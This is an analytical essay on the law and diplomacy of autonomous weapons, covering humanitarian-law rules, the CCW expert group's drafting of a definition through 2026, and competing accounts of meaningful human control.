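# Meaningful human control as a basis for banning autonomous weapons, and Austria's position

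## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the UN talks

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, and since 2014 diplomats have met under a UN arms treaty to discuss whether such weapons need rules of their own. Many states want to ban those that work without meaningful human control. This means enough human understanding, judgement and ability to limit a weapon's effects for an attack to count as a person's decision, though how much is enough remains in dispute. Austria has helped lead the push for a treaty since 2018. The debate centres on older rules about how armies may fight, and the procedure of the forum hosting it has considerably affected its course.

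An autonomous weapon has a sensor that measures something such as heat, shape, movement, weight or radar emissions. Software or a simple mechanism compares the readings with a target profile, and a match triggers a strike. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the disarmament organisation Article 36, defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. The simplest of these weapons work much like a porch light with a motion detector, which comes on whether a burglar or a cat moves within range. Neil Davison, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or victim sets off the strike, not the user, and that the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when.

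A weapon can fit this description without using artificial intelligence. Landmines do, as do some air-defence guns that shoot down incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which are flying bombs that circle an area until an operator or an onboard sensor finds a target. States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), according to *What are LAWS?*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Apart from mines, armies have mostly kept tight limits on how they use these weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes typical use against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and with an operator watching who can intervene. The same paper warns of a drift towards more kinds of target and less restricted places.

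### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law, also known as the laws of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may use force. Much of it is set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also considers the main rules on attacks to be customary law, binding even on states that have not joined the treaty. These rules do not mention autonomous weapons, but they apply to them because they cover all weapons and attacks.

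Distinction is the most basic of them. Attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets both conditions, while a civilian truck borrowed by an army to carry soldiers to the front meets them only while it is being used that way.

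A person's legal status can change within seconds, faster than a truck's. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it when they stop. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands, and another who is about to shoulder a rifle and fire. The two movements could look alike to a sensor, but only the first soldier is legally protected from attack. A target profile describes what a target looks like, while legal status often depends on what the target is doing and why. This difference hardly matters for a submarine with a distinctive sonar signature, but it can matter for a person.

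The ban on indiscriminate weapons follows from the principle of distinction. It covers weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A separate rule forbids indiscriminate attacks, which an army can commit even with a lawful weapon. An army would break this rule by activating a weapon set to strike a type of troop carrier on a road where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it as well. The ICRC goes further and says that a system whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain is already unlawful, because the user would be firing without knowing what it will hit. On that reading, some weapons that use machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, would already be illegal. The ICRC still wants new treaty rules, and it acknowledges that states disagree about how much the existing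 ones require.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Suppose an army activates a weapon set to strike one model of enemy supply truck. At noon such a truck is alone on a desert road, loaded with shells for an assault that evening. An hour later an identical truck stands empty beside a crowded bus station. The sensor would detect the same match both times. The first strike would kill no civilians and might weaken the assault. The second could kill dozens of people for little military gain, and would almost certainly be unlawful. The target profile doesn't cover who is nearby or what the truck is worth to the enemy at that hour. Somebody has to weigh the two for each attack, and they can't do it by calculation alone because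 lives and military advantage have no common unit.

Lawyers also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damaging a city's infrastructure. Some states insist on measuring the military advantage of an attack as a whole, which the ICRC accepts within limits. In its view, an army that sends loitering munitions against several radars to break one air-defence system may judge each strike by its contribution to that aim, but it must justify unconnected strikes one at a time.

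The last group of rules concerns precautions in attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must pick the target that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar advantage. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military needs. The duty to cancel is hard to reconcile with a weapon that needs nobody after activation. In the ICRC's view, the user cannot fulfil this duty merely by pointing to a built-in shut-off, and may have to choose a different weapon that lets a person step in before the strike, if one is available.

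These questions depend on when an attack begins, which is unsettled. If it begins when the sensor matches a target, no human is there to make the legal judgement. The ICRC therefore proposes that each engagement counts as an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that others disagree. Under this proposal, the commander has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. A commander can do that for a gun that guards a ship for ten minutes on an empty sea, but it looks hopeless for a weapon active over a city for a week, which is why proposals for regulation so often include limits on time, area and type of target.

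### The Martens clause and weapons reviews

Where no treaty rule applies, the Martens clause leaves people under the protection of established custom, "the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". Fyodor Martens introduced it in the preamble of the 1899 Hague Convention as a compromise in a dispute over fighters whom the treaty did not recognise as prisoners of war. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the clause is now customary law. Additional Protocol I contains a version of it, and Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, has urged states to consider autonomous weapons in light of it.

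The ICRC (2017) published an account on its law blog of the disagreement over the clause's legal force. On a narrow reading, the clause only confirms that customary law still binds states on matters a treaty does not cover. On a broad reading, which human rights organisations have often preferred, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a practice can be illegal because it offends them. The broad reading would give opponents of autonomous weapons a legal argument even if the weapons could satisfy every rule on distinction and proportionality. Under the narrow reading, they would need a new treaty or a new custom to get the same result.

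Weapons reviews take place before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers look at the weapon's normal or expected use, so they need to predict how it will behave. A change in how it functions calls for a new review. The ICRC applies this to machine learning, holding that an earlier approval no longer covers a weapon if the software changes how it selects or engages targets. A weapon that kept learning in the field would repeatedly change in ways its last review had not covered. Article 36 also leaves the review to the state that wants the weapon and provides for no outside inspector.

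### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties in March 2025. The main treaty contains mostly general provisions. The prohibitions are in its protocols, and a state can join the Convention without accepting every one. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left over from war. Any party may propose another, so a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons would fit the Convention's design.

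Supporters of a ban often point to the fourth protocol. In 1995 the parties prohibited laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before anyone had used them in battle, and 111 states had joined the protocol by March 2025. The ICRC attributes its success to timing, because no army had fielded the weapon and so none had to give it up. The ban also did not cover lasers for use against equipment. The protocol is only a partial model for autonomous weapons. Armies already own and value many of these, especially air defences, so a ban made in advance could cover only types and uses that have not yet become normal.

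The Convention's parties take decisions by consensus, which Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, distinguish from unanimity. Consensus exists when no state formally objects. A state may let a text through while recording its reservations, but a single formal objection blocks a decision. Ebo and Prizeman note that the rule has helped to keep militarily powerful states in the talks but has made progress on substance difficult. For example, the parties could agree to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them completely, and in 1997 a group of states negotiated a ban outside the Convention, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. States also negotiated a ban on cluster munitions outside the Convention about a decade later.

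The UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, can adopt texts by vote, without consensus. By Ebo and Prizeman's count, its disarmament committee put 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at the 2025 session to a vote. The Assembly can also adopt a text that failed to win consensus elsewhere. In March 2013 three states blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. But a vote cannot bind the states that lose it, because Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations and a treaty obliges only the states that join it. In 2017 a UN conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1, but no state that possesses such weapons had taken part in the negotiations.

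### The talks from 2013 to 2026

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned about autonomous weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. The Convention's parties took up the subject the same year. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* records informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, the first of which lasted four days. In 2016 the parties set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which first met in November 2017. The group is open to all the Convention's parties. Other states, international organisations and campaigners may also take part.

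The group first produced a list of guiding principles, ten in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and the parties adopted the list in November 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Under the eleventh, the interaction between human and machine should ensure that any use complies with international law. The group listed the type and extent of that interaction among the matters that needed further work, and most of the later drafting has dealt with that question.

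The parties had planned to agree on a direction at their review conference in December 2021. The expert group met for 20 days that year but could not agree on a substantive report. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running record of the talks, the group's options included a binding treaty, a political declaration and no new measures. The conference repeated that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and told the group to keep considering proposals. The Japan Times reported that the conference had ended without progress after eight years of work.

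Two more years of meetings brought modest agreement, including a 2023 report under which states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. Late in 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This required the group to draft a text but left open whether the result should be a protocol, some other treaty or a document with no legal force. From 2024 the delegations worked through successive versions of one "rolling text" under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The November 2024 version already included a prohibition on using these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The group met twice in 2024 and twice in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, a calendar from an organisation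 that monitors the talks, lists two more sessions for 2026, the second ending on 4 September, about ten weeks before the next review conference starts on 16 November.

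## The critical functions of selecting and engaging a target

Any rule on autonomous weapons has to specify which weapons it applies to. Since 2014 the usual approach has been to look at what the machine does without a person, particularly whether it performs the critical functions of selecting and engaging a target. States added a third function, identifying the target, after arguing about the word for most of two years. It appears in the elements text, the set of elements for a possible instrument that the expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026.

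Most of the automation in a weapon has nothing to do with selecting or engaging targets. A loitering munition may take off, hold its altitude, follow a route and check its battery without help, but none of this determines what it will hit. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists sensor management, communications and damage assessment after a strike among the tasks armies already automate. An aircraft that flies itself is therefore not an autonomous weapon if someone on the ground picks each target, whereas a gun fixed to a ship's deck can be one if it selects and engages targets itself.

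"Engaging" a target, the easier of the two terms to define, means applying force to it. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, found that nobody in the talks had proposed a different meaning.

Selecting is harder to define, because in military practice it is a long process involving many people. NATO staff planning a strike start from types of target that the alliance's governing council has approved. They put candidates on a list, gather intelligence on each one, check that it is a lawful target, rank it against the others and send it to a commander for approval. The attacking crew must then confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one on the list.

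No weapon in service is known to do all of this. The most cited candidate is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a loitering munition to which UN experts attributed a "fire, forget and find" capability after its reported use in Libya in March 2020. Sari points out that even if that account is right, it doesn't show that the munition did the intelligence work or the legal check on board. After people choose a type of target and an area, an autonomous weapon takes over the last steps, searching the area, finding objects that match and striking them.

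Engineers have gradually automated these last stages of targeting. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021), a think tank in Washington, lists the automated functions: finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot, and steering a munition onto a target already selected. A weapon can have several of these functions and still leave the choice of target to a person.

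Sari counts at least five meanings of "identifying" in the talks. It can mean noticing that something is there, recognising one particular object that a person has already picked, or matching whatever the sensor finds against a target profile. Some have used it to mean writing the profile before launch, and others to mean the legal judgement that an object is a military objective. The matching sense now dominates, but the expert group has never adopted a definition.

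### Why the test is about functions

The ICRC introduced the phrase "critical functions" to the debate. At an expert meeting it held in March 2014, it listed four steps, "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets". By April 2015 it had merged the earlier steps into selection, which it took to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. This left selection and attack, the two functions that appear in most definitions today.

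Delegates had other tests to choose from. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, a report on one day of the talks, records proposals to ask whether a machine could learn and adapt, or whether it had "self-determination ability". In 2018 the United Kingdom wanted to reserve the term for systems that could detect and select targets by their own reasoning. Delegates never agreed on what such autonomy consisted of. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies, reports that differences over how to define autonomy took up most of the expert group's first meeting in November 2017. The brief recommended the critical functions as a more practical place to start.

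A test based on a weapon's intelligence would also have missed much of the risk. A commander who relies on a crude heat sensor may know less about what the weapon will hit than one who relies on advanced image recognition. Switzerland made a similar point in 2018, telling the expert group that the nature of the tasks mattered, not autonomy as such.

A list of banned weapons would soon be out of date, because autonomy is often a matter of software, which an army can add to a drone, a tank or a ship's gun and switch on and off. The ban on blinding lasers works by naming one type of weapon, but that type has a single distinctive effect. A functional test also keeps existing weapons in the discussion, as the ICRC wanted. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), on an expert meeting held in March 2016, explains that experience with these weapons can help to show where the limits on autonomy should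 lie.

The same test, however, covers air defences that armies do not intend to give up. Much of the drafting since 2024 has been an attempt to exclude some familiar weapons without creating a loophole for new ones. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, a report on the September 2025 session, notes that several delegations thought the worry misplaced. Meeting the definition does not by itself ban a weapon, because the prohibitions are in a separate part of the text.

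### Four definitions compared

The ICRC's definition is the shortest of the four below. The American one comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which separately requires human judgement over the use of force. The third comes from the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The fourth is paragraph 25 of the elements text. The paragraph's opening sentence appears in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a blog post also by Sari.

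| Definition | What the machine does | Effect of choices people make beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC (2026) | Selects and engages one or more targets without human intervention | No exception stated |
| US directive (2023) | Once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator | A weapon meant to engage only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected counts as "semi-autonomous" |
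| Draft of December 2025 | Can identify, select and engage a target while no operator intervenes in those tasks | Setting the parameters of the targets does not take a weapon out |
| Paragraph 25 (September 2026) | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as a result, while no human operator intervenes | Choosing a class of targets does not take a weapon out, but choosing the specific target or specific group does |

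Only paragraph 25 has loss of life in its main sentence. The US directive applies to both lethal and non-lethal force (CNAS, 2023). The December draft kept "lethal" in the name of the weapons but added that a system still meets the definition if an army uses it only to injure people or wreck equipment. Varella counts China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on "lethal". Others, including Mexico and Switzerland, objected that the laws of war do not classify weapons by whether they kill. South Korea was still asking for a reference to lethal force in the opening sentence on 31 August 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland and New Zealand were wary of it. The final wording was close to what South Korea's side had asked for.

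How much that narrows the scope depends on the words "is capable of". Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, he said the phrase applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. A weapon that can kill therefore remains within paragraph 25 even when its mission is to destroy an unmanned radar. One that could only disable equipment would seem to fall outside the paragraph, although the US directive could still apply to it.

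The chair also explained that neither the purpose for which a system was designed nor its primary function matters, and that the group had considered proposals based on these criteria but not adopted them. Ireland had warned that a reference to design would create a loophole. Under a test of purpose, a manufacturer could describe a weapon as a remote-controlled anti-tank drone that also has an automatic mode, and that description might determine how the weapon is classified. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, depends partly on intention, since it covers weapons "intended to only engage" what an operator has selected.

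The chair's explanation is not part of paragraph 25, and future negotiators could depart from it. Türkiye, the only delegation to speak after the chair had finished, did not dispute the explanation but stated for the record that it regarded the characterisation as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

### "Identify" and targets set in advance

Campaigners were content with a July 2024 draft that mentioned only selecting and engaging a target. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed this wording as a reflection of growing convergence. An August 2024 draft used all three verbs, identify, select and engage, and the November version had "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair removed "identify", reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Some states objected that these were separate phases of targeting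 and that the shorter wording blurred the line between autonomous weapons and other weapons. "Identify" returned in December 2025, joined to the other verbs by "and".

The word could narrow the scope in two ways. First, because of the "and", a system must now be able to perform all three functions alone to meet the definition. Sari describes the resulting worry that, if selecting a target means only giving final approval, a person who approves every suggestion from a machine would be enough to keep the whole system outside the rules. Defenders of "and" replied that "and/or" could cover weapons that armies already use lawfully.

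The second depends on what "identify" means. If it means writing the target profile, almost no weapon would qualify, because people normally write the profile before launch. Varella reports that the ICRC told the September 2025 session that such a reading could require every autonomous weapon "to have the ability to pre-set their own target profile". The ICRC proposed defining identification as scanning an area and matching what is there against a preset profile. The December draft left this definition out but kept a companion sentence, under which a weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that a few observers thought the sentence inadequate.

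The adopted text looks fairly safe on this second point. Under paragraph 25(a), a weapon still counts as autonomous when people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, so it would make little sense to read "identify" as requiring the machine to invent the set itself. The worry about nominal approval is harder to dismiss, because the chair's explanation does not address how much thought a person must give to a choice before it counts as theirs.

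Other delegations had the opposite concern, that the definition would cover homing missiles and similar weapons. In March 2026 this led to a second sentence in the subparagraph, which excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The exception caused a new argument. Ireland, agreeing with Brazil and Pakistan, told the August session that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. An officer might identify a column of army trucks at dawn, and by noon the trucks could be parked among civilian ones. Ireland supported a Brazilian proposal to tie the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack.

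Delegates also disagreed about whether to write "specific group of targets", as the chair had suggested, or "group of specific targets", as the ICRC had. Bangladesh preferred the ICRC's wording because the chair's might let a machine pick out individuals within a broad category. Panama and Colombia also supported the ICRC's wording, while Spain thought that the extra "specific" added nothing. The chair kept the original order but recorded an explanation that met most of Bangladesh's concern. Under this explanation, a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they name only a category and the system works out which objects within it to engage. The explanation did not address Ireland's point about the passage of time.

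The distinction matters in law as well as in drafting. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object the attackers are about to hit. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class doesn't establish whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. People who pick the object themselves can check it before they fire, but if they pick only the class, the machine has to do part of the checking after launch. Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty when activating the weapon, whereas the ICRC holds that the user must do so before launch.

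### Hard cases

On a broad reading, an anti-vehicle mine fits the ICRC's definition because its victim sets it off. The US directive leaves mines out. Many delegations also place them outside paragraph 25, and Sari offers the reason that a mine merely reacts and does not choose between possible targets. That reason is convincing for a simple pressure plate, but less so for a mine whose fuse responds only to the magnetic signature of a heavy vehicle, since such a fuse compares a reading with a profile. The American argument that the Convention's protocol on mines already covers them is a stronger reason for leaving them out.

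The American Phalanx, a close-in gun in service since 1980 and now used by more than twenty other countries, protects ships against incoming missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode it searches for, detects, assesses, tracks and fires at threats, then checks whether it has hit them, without operator input. It meets the ICRC and US definitions, and very probably paragraph 25 too, because its users choose only the kinds of object it will shoot at and its shells can kill a pilot. It did not qualify under the British approach of 2018, because it only detected what its controller had specified.

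The definition is harder to apply when the crew turns the automatic mode off and chooses each target. The gun can still select and engage targets alone, which is the chair's test, but the crew has determined the specific target, which is the ground for the exception. The sensible result is that the exception applies until someone turns the automatic mode back on. The same gun can therefore move in and out of the definition within a minute, because paragraph 25 combines a test of what a weapon can do with an exception that depends on how people use it.

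Suppose a pilot picks one air-defence radar and fires a missile that follows that radar's emissions. The missile refines its point of impact but doesn't choose between targets. The US directive treats it as semi-autonomous, a category that includes certain "fire and forget" missiles according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Paragraph 25 excludes it through the exception for specific targets. The classification changes if the pilot sets the same missile to lock on to any radar of that type within a search area.

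The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, is the clearest case. Its users send it to an area, where it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without anyone approving the target. All four definitions cover it, provided that a strike on a crewed radar counts as capable of causing loss of life, which it surely does. Ireland's objection applies if the user claims to have had one known radar in mind. That radar may shut down during the flight and another may start transmitting nearby, and the munition could not identify which one the user meant.

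Suppose an operator watching a drone's video feed marks a vehicle, then jamming cuts the connection and onboard software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres. In response to heavy jamming, both sides in the Ukraine war had fielded drones with such guidance by 2025. Because a person chose the specific target, the drone is semi-autonomous in American terms and falls outside paragraph 25. But the software may lose sight of the vehicle behind trees and pick up a similar one on the other side. If its makers have allowed it to look for a new target of the same type, the drone is now selecting the target and the exception no longer applies. An observer who sees only the strike could not tell the two versions apart, because they differ in what the software is allowed to do after the link fails.

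**A decision-support system** proposes targets but applies no force, so it is not a weapon and none of the four definitions covers it on its own. The best-known example is Israel's Habsora, which reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data to suggest targets. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also concluded that an earlier version of the expert group's draft did not cover such software on its own. The August 2024 draft might have covered it, since it extended to systems that "support the accomplishment" of the three functions, but the group dropped those words within months. The definitions do not settle how meaningful human approval of the targets is in practice.

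A network of sensors, software and weapons is harder to classify. The December draft required the parts to be "functionally integrated", while paragraph 25 requires only that they be "operating together". The chair maintained that the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and whichever weapon is closest may fire, with the parts changing from one strike to the next. Read literally, the new wording could cover components that are not weapons, merely because they can contribute, and might oblige states to put them through a weapons review. The same reasoning applies to decision-support software. If an army connects its output directly to a drone and removes the person who approved each strike, the combination becomes an autonomous weapon, even though neither the software nor the drone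 has changed.

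## What makes human control meaningful

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a junior British defence minister, promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's doctrine seemed less definite. A 2011 note described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the software had properly assessed the rules on attacks.

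The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a reply to that doctrine by the campaign group Article 36. The group pointed out that nobody expects an autonomous weapon to operate without a human setting some of its parameters. A government could therefore keep the minister's promise and still field almost any autonomous weapon, so Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to close that gap.

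Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 briefing for diplomats, describes two extreme cases that the word "meaningful" has to exclude. In one, a weapon roams freely and kills people without reporting to anyone. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else about what is happening. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit a version of the button example to the philosopher Peter Asaro.

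People built and released the roaming weapon, but nobody decided on any particular attack, so nobody weighed the civilian harm and it is unclear who should answer for it. In the button case, a person acts before every shot, but the act doesn't depend on anything about the target. An engineer could replace the person with a wire and the same people would die. The button-presser lacks information, and with it the chance to use judgement. But information is not enough for control. An officer who watches an attack go wrong on a screen may understand the situation perfectly well, but has no control over it without a way to limit the attack beforehand or stop it once it has begun.

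Article 36 originally set conditions for each attack. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason the system has proposed a specific object as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon goes on to further attacks that each need fresh consideration.

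The phrase "meaningful human control" came into wide use before its meaning was settled. It was a major theme when the Convention's parties first met informally on autonomous weapons in May 2014, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* lists Austria among five states that strongly supported human control over individual attacks. Others left out "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that people were using the shorter phrase for control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks, often without saying which.

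### In, on and out of the loop

Armed forces and engineers often describe control by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and firing. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each strike. In 2013, for example, the crews of Britain's armed Reaper drones had to command every weapon release. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences of this kind against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is active.

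A commander chooses a target area shortly before the SMArt 155, a German artillery shell, is fired, but no human is in the loop after that. The shell's sensors search the area for something that fits a profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. Article 36 points out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match.

A person's place in the loop does not measure how much control they have. If it did, the person with the button, who approves every shot but knows nothing, would have more control than the commander who fires this shell. The commander has chosen a limited patch of ground, can find out what is on it, and knows that the shell will strike or disable itself within a short time. The scheme considers only whether a person is present just before the weapon fires. It does not distinguish a supervisor who has two minutes and a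 clear picture from one who has half a second and a blip.

The phrase "without a human in the loop" is also used loosely. *CNAS Primer on LAWS for UN Delegates* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015) applies it to every weapon meant to select and engage targets on its own, which would group a closely supervised ship's gun with a munition nobody can recall.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed a finer scale of five levels. At the top, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second level, software lists targets and a person chooses one. At the third, software picks a single target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, software picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto the strike. At the bottom, software selects and attacks targets with nobody involved. The scale is useful because it separates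 three different jobs that all count as being "in the loop", and approving one suggestion demands less thought than choosing a target. But it doesn't account for how large an area a weapon searches or for how long, so the artillery shell sits on the bottom level with a munition that searches a whole province for a day.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) conclude that no single level of human control can suit every weapon. A ship could not defend itself against missiles under rules strict enough for a weapon used against people in a town. They would vary the required control with the weapon's task and surroundings, keep a high level as the default, and allow less only where states have agreed to an exception. This is close to what careful navies already do. States would have to negotiate the exceptions one by one, so much of the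 disagreement would shift to which exceptions to allow.

### Control over the machine and control over its effects

Some campaigners have asked for control that lasts throughout an attack. In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that Sharkey helped to found, published what it considered minimum standards. A commander needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and must be able to respond if anything has changed since the planning stage. Someone must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to think about the target, the need to strike it and the likely accidental effects. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

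Horowitz and Scharre reply that hardly any weapon in history would meet this definition. Soldiers have attacked without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and a rock cannot be recalled once it is thrown. A pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, may have only seconds to decide, and then leaves a computer to guide the missile. They regard this as meaningful control. They argue that a definition that rules out even the sling cannot help identify what is new about autonomy.

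Constant command of the machine is the wrong test of meaningful human control, but the analogy with a thrown rock is a poor guide to what should replace it. A rock flies for a couple of seconds and lands roughly where the thrower aimed, so the thrower still largely controls what it hits. A weapon that searches for ten hours picks its own point of impact, and circumstances can change during the search. The means to abort an attack matter more the longer a weapon acts after the last human decision and the more freely it moves. The fact that a thrown rock can't be called back is therefore little evidence about whether a loitering munition needs an abort mechanism.

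Control over a machine and control over its effects can each exist without the other. A gun crew that shells a known bunker in an empty valley can do nothing once the shell is fired, but the crew knows fairly well what will happen. A drone operator may steer an aircraft continuously and still have little control over the effects of a strike if the picture is too blurred to show whether the people around a truck are carrying rifles or spades.

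In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) give priority to a weapon's effects. They say the law requires a user to have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of an autonomous weapon in an attack and to be able to limit them. Because the user does not know the exact target, time or place of a strike, they propose a combination of measures to compensate.

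Some control measures restrict the weapon itself. The user limits its task, the types of target, the area, the time and the force of its effects, and its makers build in ways to deactivate it or make it fail safely. Other measures control the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians away while it is active. The rest concern the operators, who may need to supervise the weapon and intervene. A warship's gun in an empty sea is safe mostly because there are no civilians nearby. If the ship enters a harbour full of ferries, that protection is gone within minutes, and the crew has to compensate with tighter settings and closer supervision, or switch to manual fire.

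Boulanin and colleagues add that ethical concerns may justify tighter limits than the law requires, particularly for weapons used against people. Certainty about a weapon's effects doesn't address the objection that no machine, however accurate, should select a person to kill.

### What somebody has to know

Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) gives the most widely cited list of conditions. The list expands on a 2013 paper by Article 36, the group Moyes directed. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. There should be timely human action, a potential for timely intervention, and accountability to a certain standard.

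Reliability includes failing gracefully, so that a fault does not become a catastrophe. A transparent system can show its user the goals and reasoning behind its actions, through controls designed for a tired soldier rather than an ideal user in a laboratory. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the weapon and the harm it could do. Where events move too fast for people, Roff and Moyes would accept intervention by another system or process. That is a large concession, because an automatic cut-off is another machine, and someone must decide beforehand when it should operate.

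They place these conditions before, during and after an attack. Designers, buyers and trainers have to make control possible, commanders have to exercise it, and courts or military disciplinary bodies have to deal with failures. The stages depend on one another, since a commander can hardly predict what a weapon will do if its makers never tested it in the kind of terrain where it is used.

Horowitz and Scharre derived their conditions from a survey of existing practice in ground, air and naval combat. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They must have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The weapon must be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control its use effectively. Horowitz and Scharre deliberately did not require that operators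 be able to recall a weapon after launch. "Fire and forget" missiles meet the conditions because trained crews understand how they behave and where they fail.

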